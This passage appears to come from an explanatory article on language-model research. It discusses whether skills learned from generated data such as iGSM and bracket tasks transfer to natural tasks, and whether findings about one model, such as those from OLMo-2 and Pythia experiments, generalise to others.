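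Scores on five other tasks each changed by no more than 0.03, or three percentage points. One of these, SCAN, has the model turn simple commands into sequences of actions, which also requires combining familiar parts in new ways. These small changes are weaker evidence than they appear, because none of the five had passed the threshold the researchers set in advance for a fair test of transfer.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for five larger open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. These models' scores on two of the outside tasks had room to rise or fall. All five reached 91% to 100% on the endings task, and none met the criterion for transfer. One version of Llama 3.1 gained 12 points on one outside task and lost 7 on SCAN. OLMo-2 lost 17 to 22 points on SCAN.

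Generated text can teach a skill that transfers better to new tasks. A language model rewrote real documents as short exercises, each of which defines a label, term or rule and asks a question that can only be answered using that definition. Fine-tuning on these exercises made the 1.7-billion-parameter model better at sorting texts into categories with made-up names, by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three unfamiliar datasets. Its performance on word endings didn't change. Each kind of training improved little beyond the particular use of the prompt that it practised.

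### Transferable skills and general findings

A skill transfers when training a model on one kind of problem makes it better at another, whereas a finding generalises when what is true of one model is also true of another. An iGSM network cannot solve the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk, because it has never encountered most of the words. Yet if probes showed that Llama 3.1 separates needed from unneeded quantities in GSM8K problems, the planning result would have generalised without any transfer. Conversely, training a model on brackets first might help it learn English faster even if nothing researchers discovered inside a bracket network was true of a language model.

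Evidence about models trained on generated data can still bear on models trained on natural data. When generated data speeds up training on natural data, the two tasks probably share some computation, which gives researchers a reason to look for it in both. The bracket studies suggest that the shared computation may not be the one researchers expected.

A failure to transfer is weak evidence about generality when the model can't read the second kind of problem, and stronger evidence when it can handle both. OLMo-2 became nearly perfect at combining endings while getting worse at combining commands, so a single model can perform quite differently on two similar-looking tasks. Even a large model that plans on iGSM problems might not plan on GSM8K, so researchers would have to run the probes on both.

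A finding can also generalise without being useful for training. Even if iGSM networks and language models trace dependencies by the same method, training on iGSM first would help only if the model kept that method. Stern and colleagues followed three models across the switch to natural text, and each immediately began to lose its ability on the earlier data, even when that data was program code. Models that had the same data in every batch kept and improved that ability, but most didn't become clearly better at natural text.

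Yang and colleagues also tested directly whether a finding generalized. During the pretraining of OLMo-2, with 7 billion weights, the word that named the requested value became more influential than the nearest example at some point between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy passed chance only at about 1.5 to 1.8 trillion tokens. The two changes came in the same order in most other models that learned the task. The researchers predicted the same order when they fine-tuned Pythia, with 1.4 billion weights, on the task itself. Instead, accuracy rose above chance within 10 or 20 steps, and the shift in influence came at step 20. Pythia was smaller and had already finished its pretraining, so the comparison isn't exact. But a researcher who had seen only the fine-tuning would have misunderstood how language models acquire the skill from natural text.
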